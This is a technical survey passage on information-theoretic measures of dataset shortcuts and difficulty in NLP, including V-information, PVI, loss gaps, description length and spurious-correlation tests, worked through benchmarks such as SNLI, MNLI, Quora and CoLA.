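The 18% of texts in which only the cue is wrong contribute 0.224 nats, or 90% of the average gap. These classifiers are ideal, so a negative gap in a single text doesn't mean that training went wrong. The conditional score for one example has q(y | x_s, x) in place of q(y | x), and both terms use the same model family.

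### PVI from large language models

Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two prompts instead. The first contains a few labelled examples followed by the text in question, and the second contains the same labels with the texts left out. The in-context PVI is the log-probability that the model gives the correct label with the first prompt minus the log-probability it gives that label with the second.

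The method takes little compute, but its values are hard to interpret as amounts of information. MNLI has three nearly equally common labels, so a null model that has learned their frequencies has a loss of about 1.58 bits on each example, and no example can have a PVI much above that. But GPT-3's correct predictions on MNLI had an average in-context PVI of 2.57 bits, so the prompt without texts must have produced label probabilities far from the real frequencies. On CoLA, GPT-3 was right 72% of the time, and its in-context PVI averaged 1.16 bits for correct predictions and −7.68 for incorrect ones. The overall average was therefore about −1.3 bits, although V-information can't be negative.

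Lu and colleagues advise comparing in-context PVI values with one another instead of interpreting a single value, but even the comparisons depend on the prompt. Across pairs of prompts with different examples, the median correlation was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. *PromptNCE* (2026) describes a later method that also avoids training and combines a language model's probability estimates into pointwise mutual information. This quantity is related to PVI but differs from it because it is not defined relative to a model family.

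Other recent work still uses fine-tuned models. Frey and Ethayarajh applied PVI to product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to find out whether sellers' texts had become more informative for AI agents. The label was GPT-5-mini's decision whether to select each product. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the listing text, separately for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Usable information about the decision rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. The separate models matter because V-information is defined for a particular data distribution, and a model trained on the older listings could do badly on newer ones merely because the style had changed.

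*Empowering Large Language Models in Wireless Communication* (2025) also uses models fine-tuned with and without the input to guide further fine-tuning. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to choose which training examples to drop.

For classification, the null model does not need training. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderators' decisions on Reddit, counts the labels in the training data instead. It also splits the comments into five parts and scores each part with a RoBERTa model trained on the other four, so every comment gets a held-out PVI. The same five-way split could be used for the shortcut classifier to get pointwise loss gaps for a whole dataset.

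### Sending the labels in blocks

V-information concerns the best model in a family, regardless of how much data it takes to find that model. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) takes that amount of data into account. The method is named after Jorma Rissanen, who proposed the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest encoding of it.

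A sender and a receiver both have the texts, but only the sender has the labels. They start with identical untrained models and agree on how to train them. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. The first block has 64 labels. With no trained model yet, each costs log₂ m bits, where m is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train on all the labels sent so far. They set aside 10% of these for choosing training settings and deciding when to stop.
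3. The sender encodes the next block with the trained model. A label to which the model gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

The code length is the total loss on new examples as the model learns. It equals the area under the learning curve, which plots that loss against the number of examples already learned. A feature is useful if giving it to both the sender and the receiver shortens the code.

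Perez and colleagues split up to 10,000 examples per dataset into nine blocks. Each block multiplied the total number of labels by a fixed factor, about 1.9 for 10,000 examples. The last block therefore contained nearly half of the labels, and no model trained on more than about 5,300. To depend less on any single model, they trained ten, from a bag-of-words classifier to RoBERTa-large, and encoded each block with whichever model gave the shortest code. Telling the receiver which model to use takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per block, which is negligible compared with the 15,850 bits needed to send 10,000 three-way labels without a model.

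To measure the value of word order, Perez and colleagues shuffled the words in every text and compared the code lengths. On MNLI, the code was about 75% as long with shuffled text as with label frequencies alone, and about 50% as long with text in its normal order. Word order thus saves roughly 0.4 bits (0.27 nats) per label. On CoLA, shuffled sentences did not shorten the code at all, as expected for a task that involves judging grammar. Earlier studies trained models on normal text, shuffled only the test examples, and concluded that models hardly use word order on such datasets. Perez and colleagues also shuffled the training text, so their result shows how much models can learn from the words without their order. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained on shuffled text and found that it keeps most of the information in SNLI that BERT can use.

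The method can also evaluate information that someone adds to a text. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, marking the words that justify the label shortened the code more than adding a written explanation did. But the annotators knew the label when they chose the words, so the marks may partly reveal it.

### Code length and final loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues object that code length depends on the order of the examples, which makes it unsuitable for measuring a dataset's difficulty, whereas V-information is a property of the distribution the examples come from. Perez and colleagues shuffle the examples and average over five random seeds. They also interpret only differences between code lengths from the same set of models. These steps address the effect of order but not the effect of the amount of data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations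 by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, observe that description length is specific to a dataset of a particular size, and that estimates of mutual information have the same limitation.

Perez and colleagues answer that the final loss does not show how hard something was to learn. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and researchers disagreed about whether it helps to split these questions into simpler ones. Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that answered the simpler questions, which shortened the code. The benefit was largest at intermediate losses and shrank as the models approached their lowest loss, because by then they could learn the task without help. Studies that measured only final performance had found little benefit.

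A hypothetical example shows why both views are partly right. A classifier can use either of two features to reach a final loss of 0.3 nats on a two-label task. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.3 after 100 examples with the easy feature and after 5,000 with the hard one. Code lengths are in nats.

| Feature | Code for 10,000 labels | Code for 100,000 labels | Part above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
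| Easy | 3,039 | 30,039 | 39 |
| Hard | 4,965 | 31,965 | 1,965 |

Both features have the same V-information, even though the hard feature needs fifty times as much data as the easy one. Their code lengths differ, but the gap depends on how many labels are used. The hard feature's code is 63% longer with 10,000 labels and 6% longer with 100,000. Only the values in the last column are the same at both sizes. Whitney and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, surplus description length, which adds up only the loss above a chosen target.

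*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) similarly splits the code, for observers with limited computing power, into what the model learned and what remains unpredictable. One of its estimates of the learned part is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. On real data, this part usually grows with dataset size because more examples let a model find finer patterns. It is therefore less stable than the last column suggests, but reporting it with the final loss gives more information than either number alone.

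The choice between code length and final loss affects the size of the gap for shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues' runs with smaller training sets suggest that shortcuts take fewer examples to learn than the rest of the task. A code-length version of the loss gap would include the early blocks, when the model has seen too few examples to learn much from the text, so it would probably be smaller per label than the gap between final losses. Hewitt and colleagues note that conditioning also works with description length. One would send the labels once to a receiver that has only the shortcut and once to a receiver that has both the shortcut and the text. Optional ignorance would not guarantee a positive result in the early blocks, because a model has to learn from examples which inputs to ignore.

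## Choosing what counts as a shortcut

Before measuring the loss gap, conditional V-information or code length, researchers must choose which feature to treat as the shortcut. This choice can change the result more than the choice of method does. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, BERT extracted about 1.19 bits of label information from SNLI. Subtracting the information it extracted from the shortcut alone leaves 0.89 bits if the shortcut is the words that the two sentences share, 0.62 bits if it is the hypothesis, and only 0.07 bits if it is the full text in scrambled order.

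### Four numbers per text

Zhu and colleagues compute two numbers for a single text and four for a pair of sentences. For the MNLI pair about the facts, the punctuation rate is 2/14, or 0.14, and the stopword rate is 8/14, or 0.57. The other two numbers are the overlap ratios, which divide the number of shared tokens by the length of each sentence. "What can make Physics easy to learn?" has 8 tokens and "How can you make physics easy to learn?" has 9. They share 7 if one ignores capitals, so the ratios are 0.88 and 0.78. (Zhu and colleagues count one token more and give 8/10 for the second ratio.)

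These numbers don't depend on word order and depend little on which words occur. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the hypotheses "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" have identical values on all four features, although only the first follows from the premise.

The features can also carry information that their names do not suggest. If each sentence in a pair ends with one punctuation mark and contains no others, the punctuation rate is 2 divided by the pair's total length, so a classifier that receives the rate also receives the length.

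Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some stopwords have meaning, since *I*, *you* and *they* specify who is involved, but argue that this meaning is irrelevant to many tasks. For example, "I like this movie" and "You like this movie" are both positive. Leaving negations out of the stopword count is also a judgment about what is relevant to the task. It treats *no* as task-specific information, whereas Gururangan and colleagues listed *no* among the cues that crowd workers had left in SNLI.

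With punctuation and stopwords as the shortcut, the loss gap is 0.68 nats for MNLI and 0.31 for Quora. Adding overlap reduces it to 0.64 and 0.23. The full-input classifier's loss is the same in both gaps and cancels out of the difference, so the reductions of 0.04 and 0.08 nats don't depend on how well BERT and related models use the text. They measure only how much overlap helps predict the label beyond the punctuation and stopword rates.

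Full overlap is rare in MNLI, which helps explain why the reduction seems small for the dataset that made overlap the standard example of a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 training pairs (0.6%) in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Although 89% of these pairs are entailments, knowing whether a pair is one of them provides only about 0.004 nats. Most of the 0.04-nat reduction must therefore come from partial overlap.

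Any cue outside the chosen features counts as task-specific, and on MNLI these cues are substantial. Poliak and colleagues' network got 55.5% of labels right from the hypothesis alone. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, a hypothesis must then carry at least

ln 3 − [h(0.445) + 0.445 ln 2] = 0.10 nats

about its label, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. This is a floor, and the real figure is probably higher. For SNLI the same calculation gives 0.26 nats, while BERT extracts 0.40. The four features may capture some of this information, but they include no measure of vocabulary, so most of it probably remains in MNLI's 0.64. Zhu and colleagues call it unrealistic to list every shortcut and present their score as relative to the ones a researcher has identified.

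### Whole parts of the input

One can instead treat a large part of the input as the shortcut. Ethayarajh and colleagues made several versions of SNLI and fine-tuned BERT on each. One of their examples pairs the hypothesis "Two girls kiss" with a longer premise in which two girls kiss a man on the cheeks. The shuffled version changes the hypothesis to "kiss two . girls" and scrambles the premise separately. The overlap version keeps "Two girls" in both sentences and replaces the other words with a mask symbol. The table gives the mean PVI in bits, and its last column averages the three classes, which are almost equally common.

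| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Overlap | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provides 48% of the information that BERT can use from the full premise-hypothesis pair. The hypothesis is about equally useful for all three labels, while word overlap between the two sentences helps most with entailment. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is because the easiest way to write an entailed sentence is to copy part of the premise. Pairs with no shared words have the lowest mean PVI within the entailment class and the highest within the contradiction class. These class values are averages from a model trained on all three labels, not V-information,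 which would be zero for a dataset with only one label.

The overlap version of SNLI contains much more information than the two ratios Zhu and colleagues use for MNLI. It shows which words the two sentences share and where those words appear, and the masks reveal the length of both sentences. The 0.30 bits (0.21 nats) for SNLI and the 0.04 nats for MNLI therefore measure different features on different datasets, although both features are called "overlap".

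If only a few narrow features count as shortcuts, the remainder still contains many others. Counting the whole hypothesis as a shortcut removes too much, because a person who understands the task also has to read the hypothesis, and some of its information is ordinary knowledge about which situations are likely. If only part of the hypothesis's information counts as a shortcut, SNLI's remainder is somewhere between 0.62 and 1.19 bits.

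Scrambled text is an even less natural choice of shortcut, because the words keep their meanings. A reader can guess the original order of "kiss two . girls". The 1.11 bits show that BERT rarely needs word order to label SNLI's captions. Sentences like those about the judge and the actor, where word order matters, are exceptions in SNLI.

Perez and colleagues seem to contradict this, since word order shortened their code by about 0.4 bits per label on MNLI. But the length of their code includes the losses from early training, and none of their models trained on more than about 5,300 labels. BERT trained on over half a million SNLI pairs, and only its final loss counts. A language model pretrained on ordinary text probably needs many examples to adapt to scrambled text, which would lengthen the code without affecting the final loss much.

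The datasets may also differ. Perez and colleagues hid logical words such as *not* and *every* and compared this with hiding the same number of random words. The logical words were especially important on MNLI, but SNLI was not among the datasets where they mattered more than random words. What *not* negates depends on its position in the sentence. Running both measures on one dataset would separate these explanations.

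In the hate speech dataset DWMW17, the 50 potentially offensive words carry 0.490 of the 0.724 bits that BERT can use, so treating them as a shortcut leaves only 0.234 bits for the rest of the text. But one of the three labels is "offensive", and whether a tweet contains an offensive word is relevant to that label. Ethayarajh and colleagues worry that a model could score well by matching these words and miss hate speech that avoids them. That is a good reason to report the 0.490 bits, whether or not one calls the words a shortcut.

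### Scores for single words

Training a separate model for every word in a vocabulary would be impractical. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use one trained model and delete words from its input. For a word t and a class C, they take the held-out examples of class C that contain t and average

−log₂ q(y | x without t) + log₂ q(y | x).

This score is the number of bits by which the loss rises when the word is deleted. In SNLI, *Nobody* has the highest score for contradiction, at 7.26 bits, which means that deleting it typically reduces the probability of the correct label by a factor of about 150. *Not* scores 4.90 and *no* scores 4.46. The top words for entailment are *nap* (3.26) and *bald* (3.18), and the top word for neutral is *tall* (4.25).

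These scores measure how much the model relies on a word, not how strongly the word correlates with a label. *Crying* scores 2.73 for entailment and 2.94 for contradiction, and *sleeping* and *not* also appear in both lists. The same word can't indicate two opposite labels, but it can be essential to the meaning of sentences with either label. Deleting a word may also leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, which could itself raise the loss.

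The lists are still useful for finding problems. In DWMW17, racial and homophobic slurs have the highest scores for hate speech. Variants of the same slurs that Black speakers use among themselves score highly for "offensive", though these uses are often not offensive, which suggests a bias in the labels. In CoLA, which labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, single words are strong signals only for the unacceptable class. *Book* scores 2.74 bits for that class, while no word scores above 0.27 bits for acceptable sentences.

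Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test the correlation directly and need no model. Suppose a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of these occurrences are in examples with a certain label, and the label's share would be p₀ if the word were uninformative. They compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

and count the word as an artefact if z is too large for chance. For SNLI, p₀ is 1/3. They use a significance level of 0.01 and divide it by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary (the Bonferroni correction), which puts the cutoff at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times is then an artefact if its label share exceeds 57%, and one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on the label share when labels are balanced. The test also finds frequent words that lean slightly towards one label,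 such as *for* and *to* for neutral.

A word that passes this test may carry almost no information. In a dataset of N texts, the presence of a fairly rare word provides approximately z²/(2N) nats of information about the label. With SNLI's 570,000 pairs, a word just above the cutoff provides about 0.00002 nats, whatever its frequency. Thousands of such words together could provide more information, but the test alone does not show how much.

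The result also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as selective rejection. For example, a writer might draw examples from a source with two equally common labels and discard a share r of the negative ones that contain *amazing*. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.1 this is 52.6%, and the word crosses a cutoff of 5 after roughly 9,000 occurrences. More examples from the same writer make the bias easier to detect but don't reduce it. An estimate of V-information, by contrast, approaches a fixed value as the dataset grows.

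Gardner and colleagues also checked whether slight correlations affect models. They gave single words as input to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the top 50, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They note that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

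### Disagreement about spurious correlations

Gardner and colleagues call any correlation between a single word and the label spurious, arguing that in a language understanding task the information should lie in how words combine. *Amazing* occurs more often in positive reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge by the word alone. The correlation therefore reflects how often people use the word in each kind of review. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the correlation, but say it has to be removed when the aim is to test understanding.

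This position does not determine a shortcut variable, although it appears to remove the need for judgment because anyone can count words. If X_s is the full set of words in a text, the four reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" contain no task-specific information, because the set of words determines the label. Yet each word is uninformative alone, so the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test. A shortcut classifier that only adds up evidence from separate words, such as logistic regression, would fit their definition better. Its loss on these reviews is 0.693 nats, so the whole label counts as task-specific.

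*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) makes the related criticism that the test covers only individual features. It instead trains logistic regression on single words and two-word sequences from benchmark prompts to see whether, in combination, they predict the answers.

Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that the term "spurious" combines. A feature is informative if it correlates with the label. The label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature leaves the label the same. In "the pizza was amazing", both *pizza* and *amazing* may correlate with positive sentiment, *pizza* because reviewers like it. Replacing *pizza* with *movie* usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing *amazing* with *greasy* reverses it. Some reviewers could also dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use *amazing* as an insult. Eisenstein would focus on correlations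 like the one with *pizza*, where the feature is informative but the label is invariant to it.

Eisenstein's toy grammar also shows how much informativeness depends on frequencies. Suppose each review reads "was great", "wasn't great", "was bad" or "wasn't bad", and half the reviews are positive and half negative. Information is measured in nats.

| Reviews that use *wasn't* | *Was* or *wasn't* alone | Adjective alone | Both |
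|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of positive, 10% of negative | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 10% of positive, 90% of negative | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% of positive, 50% of negative | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The words mean the same in every row. By Gardner and colleagues' criterion, the adjective is an artefact in the first row, negation is an artefact in the second, and the third row has no artefacts. Only an exact balance removes both correlations, and a larger grammar would need many more balances to hold at once. Changing either word reverses the sentiment in all three rows, so the invariance criterion also treats negation and adjectives alike. Someone who considers only negation suspicious needs a further reason. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

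Such knowledge can be hard to get. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if only causal correlations count as genuine, identifying the spurious ones requires determining causes first. Even the automated search in *UNMASK* relies on a preset limit to exclude cues as "definitional" if they occur in too large a share of a label's examples.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner and colleagues' premise but argue that applying it fully would leave a model nothing to learn. If any word can mislead because context may change its meaning, so can any phrase. They give a training set with "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word is balanced, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the phrases as well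 would require each one to appear equally often with both labels, so the phrases would no longer help predict the label. In general, a dataset that is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text has zero mutual information between text and label. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones.

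Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a balance would be desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model without defaults would be worse at understanding language. They would rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to stop models from learning.

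However, their own example shows the risk of defaults. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

### Sentiment words, negation and overlap

Sentiment words are the hardest case for Gardner and colleagues' view. Perez and colleagues found adjectives far more useful than other parts of speech on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. A score that treated every correlated word as a shortcut would therefore remove much of what makes a review positive or negative. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) is more moderate. It calls *good* in a review a heuristic, a reasonable rule that fails under negation or sarcasm, and reserves "spurious" for patterns with little or no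 linguistic basis.

The correlation is also difficult to remove. Gardner and colleagues examined datasets whose texts people had edited slightly and then relabelled. They showed, under strong independence assumptions, that such edits remove single-word correlations if about half of them change the label. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the median rate of label changes across words was 43%, and almost all the correlations disappeared. For IMDB, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked the same as before. One would expect this if editors reversed a review by replacing *great* with *awful*, since each word then stays with its usual label.

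Negation in inference is a mixed case. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing *not* removes the contradiction, so the label depends on the word. They measure this dependence with the probability of necessity, the chance that replacing a feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. *Not* often has high necessity but low sufficiency. Even its necessity depends on context, because "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" with or without *not*.

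But crowd workers also negated premises out of habit. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) observes that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. The label counts in SNLI or MNLI combine the effects of the word's meaning and the habit. A second dataset can help separate them, but only if someone decides that its frequencies are the right standard, so Eisenstein is right that data are not enough even in this case, where they help most.

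Overlap in paraphrase detection does not fit either criterion well. Because it is a relation between two questions rather than a word, Gardner and colleagues' definition covers it only if it counts as a simple feature, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The invariance criterion gives no single answer, because replacing a word with a synonym lowers the overlap but keeps the meaning, while replacing it with an unrelated word lowers the overlap and changes the meaning. Questions can also differ in meaning with full overlap, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Schwartz and Stanovsky's defaults fit better, since two questions that share nearly all their words usually mean the same thing, but a model also has to learn when they don't.

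Joshi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity for inference by considering the replacement of a word with a random one that fits the sentence. The new word is usually not a synonym, so overlap has high necessity for entailment. Their experiments on MNLI support treating overlap differently from an irrelevant cue. They trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, and it did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments. When they grouped the pairs by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", a mark they had added, performance hardly differed between groups. Removing overlap from the model's internal representations sharply reduced its accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, whereas removing the "!!" had little effect.

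The same reasoning applies to Quora, where changing a shared word at random would often turn a matching pair into a non-matching one. Quora has 0.31 nats of task-specific information if overlap counts as part of the meaning and 0.23 if it counts as a shortcut. The difference is a quarter of the larger score, compared with 6% for MNLI.

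## What the scores say about the difficulty of benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues compare four datasets. The shortcut consists of the punctuation and stopword rates, plus word overlap for the two sentence-pair datasets. The accuracies are those of the full-input classifiers on the development data.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Loss gap, nats | Loss gap with overlap, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 85% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
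| IMDB | 92% | 0.43 | – |
| Yelp | 97% | 0.41 | – |
| Quora Question Pairs | 89% | 0.31 | 0.23 |

They interpret each score as the amount of linguistic knowledge needed to classify a text. On this reading, MNLI requires about 0.25 nats more than IMDB and about 0.4 nats more than Quora, which is 2.2 times Quora's amount. They add that neural models "rely more on the artifacts" on Quora than on MNLI. They argue that accuracy would not reveal this contrast because the best accuracies on the two datasets are similar.

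A score of 85% on MNLI is better than 89% on Quora when both are compared with a classifier that always gives the most common label. That baseline scores 35% on MNLI and 63% on Quora, so the MNLI classifier covers 77% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, and the Quora classifier covers 70%.

### Dividing by the label entropy

The loss gap has a similar problem, because the label entropy limits how much information a text can supply. Quora's label entropy depends on the share of matching pairs, which is 37% according to GLUE. Zhu and colleagues don't divide their scores by the label entropy, so the last column below gives that ratio, calculated from their published figures.

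| Dataset | H(Y), nats | Loss gap, nats | Loss gap as a share of H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.099 | 0.68 | 62% |
| IMDB | 0.693 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Yelp | 0.693 | 0.41 | 59% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 0.659 | 0.31 | 47% |

When each score is divided by the dataset's label entropy, the difference between MNLI and IMDB disappears. MNLI still scores higher than Quora, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.2. The label entropies of MNLI and Quora differ by 0.44 nats, more than their scores do (0.37 nats). Some contrast between the two remains when the shortcut includes overlap, with shares of 58% for MNLI and 35% for Quora.

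The raw scores count the extra information needed to choose among three labels rather than two, but that amount depends on how the dataset's makers defined the labels. If someone merged MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels, a reader would no longer need to tell those two apart, but deciding whether one sentence implies another would be just as hard. The label entropy would fall to 0.64 nats, so MNLI could not reach its current score of 0.68, even with a perfect classifier and no useful shortcut.

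### What a low score leaves open

Quora's low score could mean that its shortcuts are informative, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, or that the full-input classifier performs poorly. Let shortcut information mean the label entropy minus the shortcut classifier's loss. Then

H(Y) − loss gap = shortcut information + full-input loss.

For Quora, the left side is 0.659 − 0.31 = 0.349 nats. The published scores don't determine how this divides between the two terms on the right, shortcut information and the full-input classifier's loss, but the accuracy sets limits if the classifier is calibrated. The loss is highest, at 0.347 nats, if the classifier has the same confidence, 0.89, in every prediction. That would leave only 0.002 nats of shortcut information. The loss is lowest, at 0.152 nats, if the classifier is certain about 78% of the pairs and guesses on the other 22%, which would leave 0.197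 nats.

The same calculation for all four datasets gives these ranges, in nats:

| Dataset | H(Y) − loss gap | Full-input loss if calibrated | Shortcut information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Yelp | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.20 |

The ranges for MNLI and Quora are almost the same, so these figures don't show which dataset has more informative punctuation and stopword rates. The classifier's errors could explain nearly all of Quora's shortfall. Rounding in the published scores and accuracies can move the limits by about 0.01 nats, which doesn't change this conclusion.

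Yelp is the only dataset that must have substantial shortcut information if its classifier is calibrated. A calibrated classifier with 97% accuracy has a full-input loss of at most 0.13 nats, so the two rates must supply at least 0.15 nats, about as much as a cue that is right 76% of the time. The classifier could instead be overconfident, but if it were equally confident in every prediction, its confidence would have to exceed 99.99% for the shortcut information to be zero. The published figures therefore give stronger evidence of informative shortcuts for Yelp than for Quora, although Yelp has the higher score.

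Comparing the losses themselves would resolve this question. Zhu and colleagues plot the full-input losses against accuracy, but their table of scores includes neither those losses nor the shortcut classifiers' losses. Even with both, the comparison would show only how much label information the shortcuts carry, not whether the full-input classifiers use them.

### Two opposite readings of the same information

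Ethayarajh and colleagues also compare datasets by V-information, the amount of label information a model extracts. They define a dataset's difficulty as its lack of V-information, so a dataset with more of it is easier. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, take a larger loss gap to mean that a dataset requires more knowledge, although the loss gap is itself the V-information of the text minus that of the shortcut.

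If a better model lowers the full-input loss on Quora by 0.05 nats, the V-information and the loss gap both rise by 0.05 nats. The higher V-information can be read as Quora becoming easier, and the larger loss gap as Quora requiring more linguistic knowledge, although its text and labels haven't changed.

The two readings can also rank datasets in opposite orders. If the classifiers are calibrated, the accuracies in Zhu and colleagues' table imply at least 0.57 nats of V-information for MNLI and at most 0.51 for Quora. MNLI would then be easier than Quora by Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition, but by Zhu and colleagues' definition it requires more than twice as much knowledge.

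A loss gap measures how much information the full-input classifier succeeded in extracting beyond the shortcut. A dataset that requires knowledge no current model has would therefore get a loss gap near zero.

Three invented datasets show why one number can't describe difficulty. Each contains film reviews with equally common positive and negative labels. In the noisy dataset, annotators gave 11% of the reviews the wrong label at random, and no shortcut predicts the label. In the shortcut dataset, the text determines every label, but the stopword rate also indicates the right label for 89% of the reviews. The clean dataset has neither problem. With ideal classifiers, the values in nats are:

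| Dataset | Shortcut part | Remainder | Residual uncertainty | V-information | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 89% |
| Shortcut | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| Clean | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |

The noisy and shortcut datasets have the same remainder, although the noisy dataset needs new labels and the shortcut dataset needs new texts. V-information differs between these two datasets but is the same for the shortcut and clean datasets. The shortcut part, the remainder and the residual uncertainty together distinguish all three. For real datasets, the full-input loss replaces the residual uncertainty and includes any information the model failed to extract.

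*Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) produced this kind of conflict when it compared IMDB reviews with versions that crowd workers had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The edited reviews had slightly higher PVI, the V-information of a single example, which suggests that they were easier. They also had less spurious bias, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that they were harder. Both can be true, because the measures describe different parts of the label information. The evidence is weak, though, because neither difference was significant. The only significant changes were in perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) and in the counts of sentences, words and syllables.

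### Difficult examples and wrong labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT extracts more label information from SNLI than from MNLI, and least from CoLA. They expected MNLI to be harder than SNLI because MNLI's sentences come from many genres. These two datasets can be compared fairly because both have three almost equally common labels. Comparing CoLA with SNLI is misleading because CoLA's label entropy is only 0.88 bits, while BERT extracts about 1.19 bits from SNLI. CoLA would look harder than SNLI even if a classifier predicted its labels perfectly. BERT extracts 75% of the label entropy in SNLI.

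PVI gives more detail than the dataset average because it scores each example. For each dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the mean PVI of the examples BERT classified correctly with the mean for those it got wrong. The last column converts the difference between the two means into a ratio.

| Dataset | Difference in mean PVI, bits | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.03 | 8.2 |
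| MNLI | 2.87 | 7.3 |
| CoLA | 2.45 | 5.5 |

In SNLI, the null model gives each label a probability of about one third. The typical probability of the correct label was about eight times as high for correct predictions as for wrong ones. Some difference is inevitable, because a prediction is correct only if the correct label gets the highest probability.

They also found that predictions start to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits in all three datasets, and they present this as an advantage over accuracy, which can't be compared across different sets of labels. But most of this pattern follows from the definition of PVI. With three equally common labels, a correct label that gets more than half of the probability is always the one predicted. Its PVI is then above log₂(0.5 ÷ 1/3), or 0.58 bits, so errors can occur only below that value. In CoLA, where 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable,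 errors occur below −0.50 bits for acceptable sentences and below 0.76 for unacceptable ones. CoLA therefore has two thresholds instead of a single one at 0.5, and the 0.5 threshold would not apply to a dataset with very different label frequencies.

Models agree about which examples are hard, although the definition of PVI does not guarantee this. For SNLI, the PVI values from any two of the models that Ethayarajh and colleagues compared had a correlation above 0.80. Examples on which more human annotators agreed also had higher PVI on average. For CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. They attribute this to CoLA's lower V-information, because if a dataset contained no usable information, PVI would be mostly noise and the correlations would be close to zero. The ranking of examples by PVI was also fairly stable during training. BERT's SNLI values after one epoch had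 a correlation of 0.84 with those after five epochs and 0.76 with those after ten.

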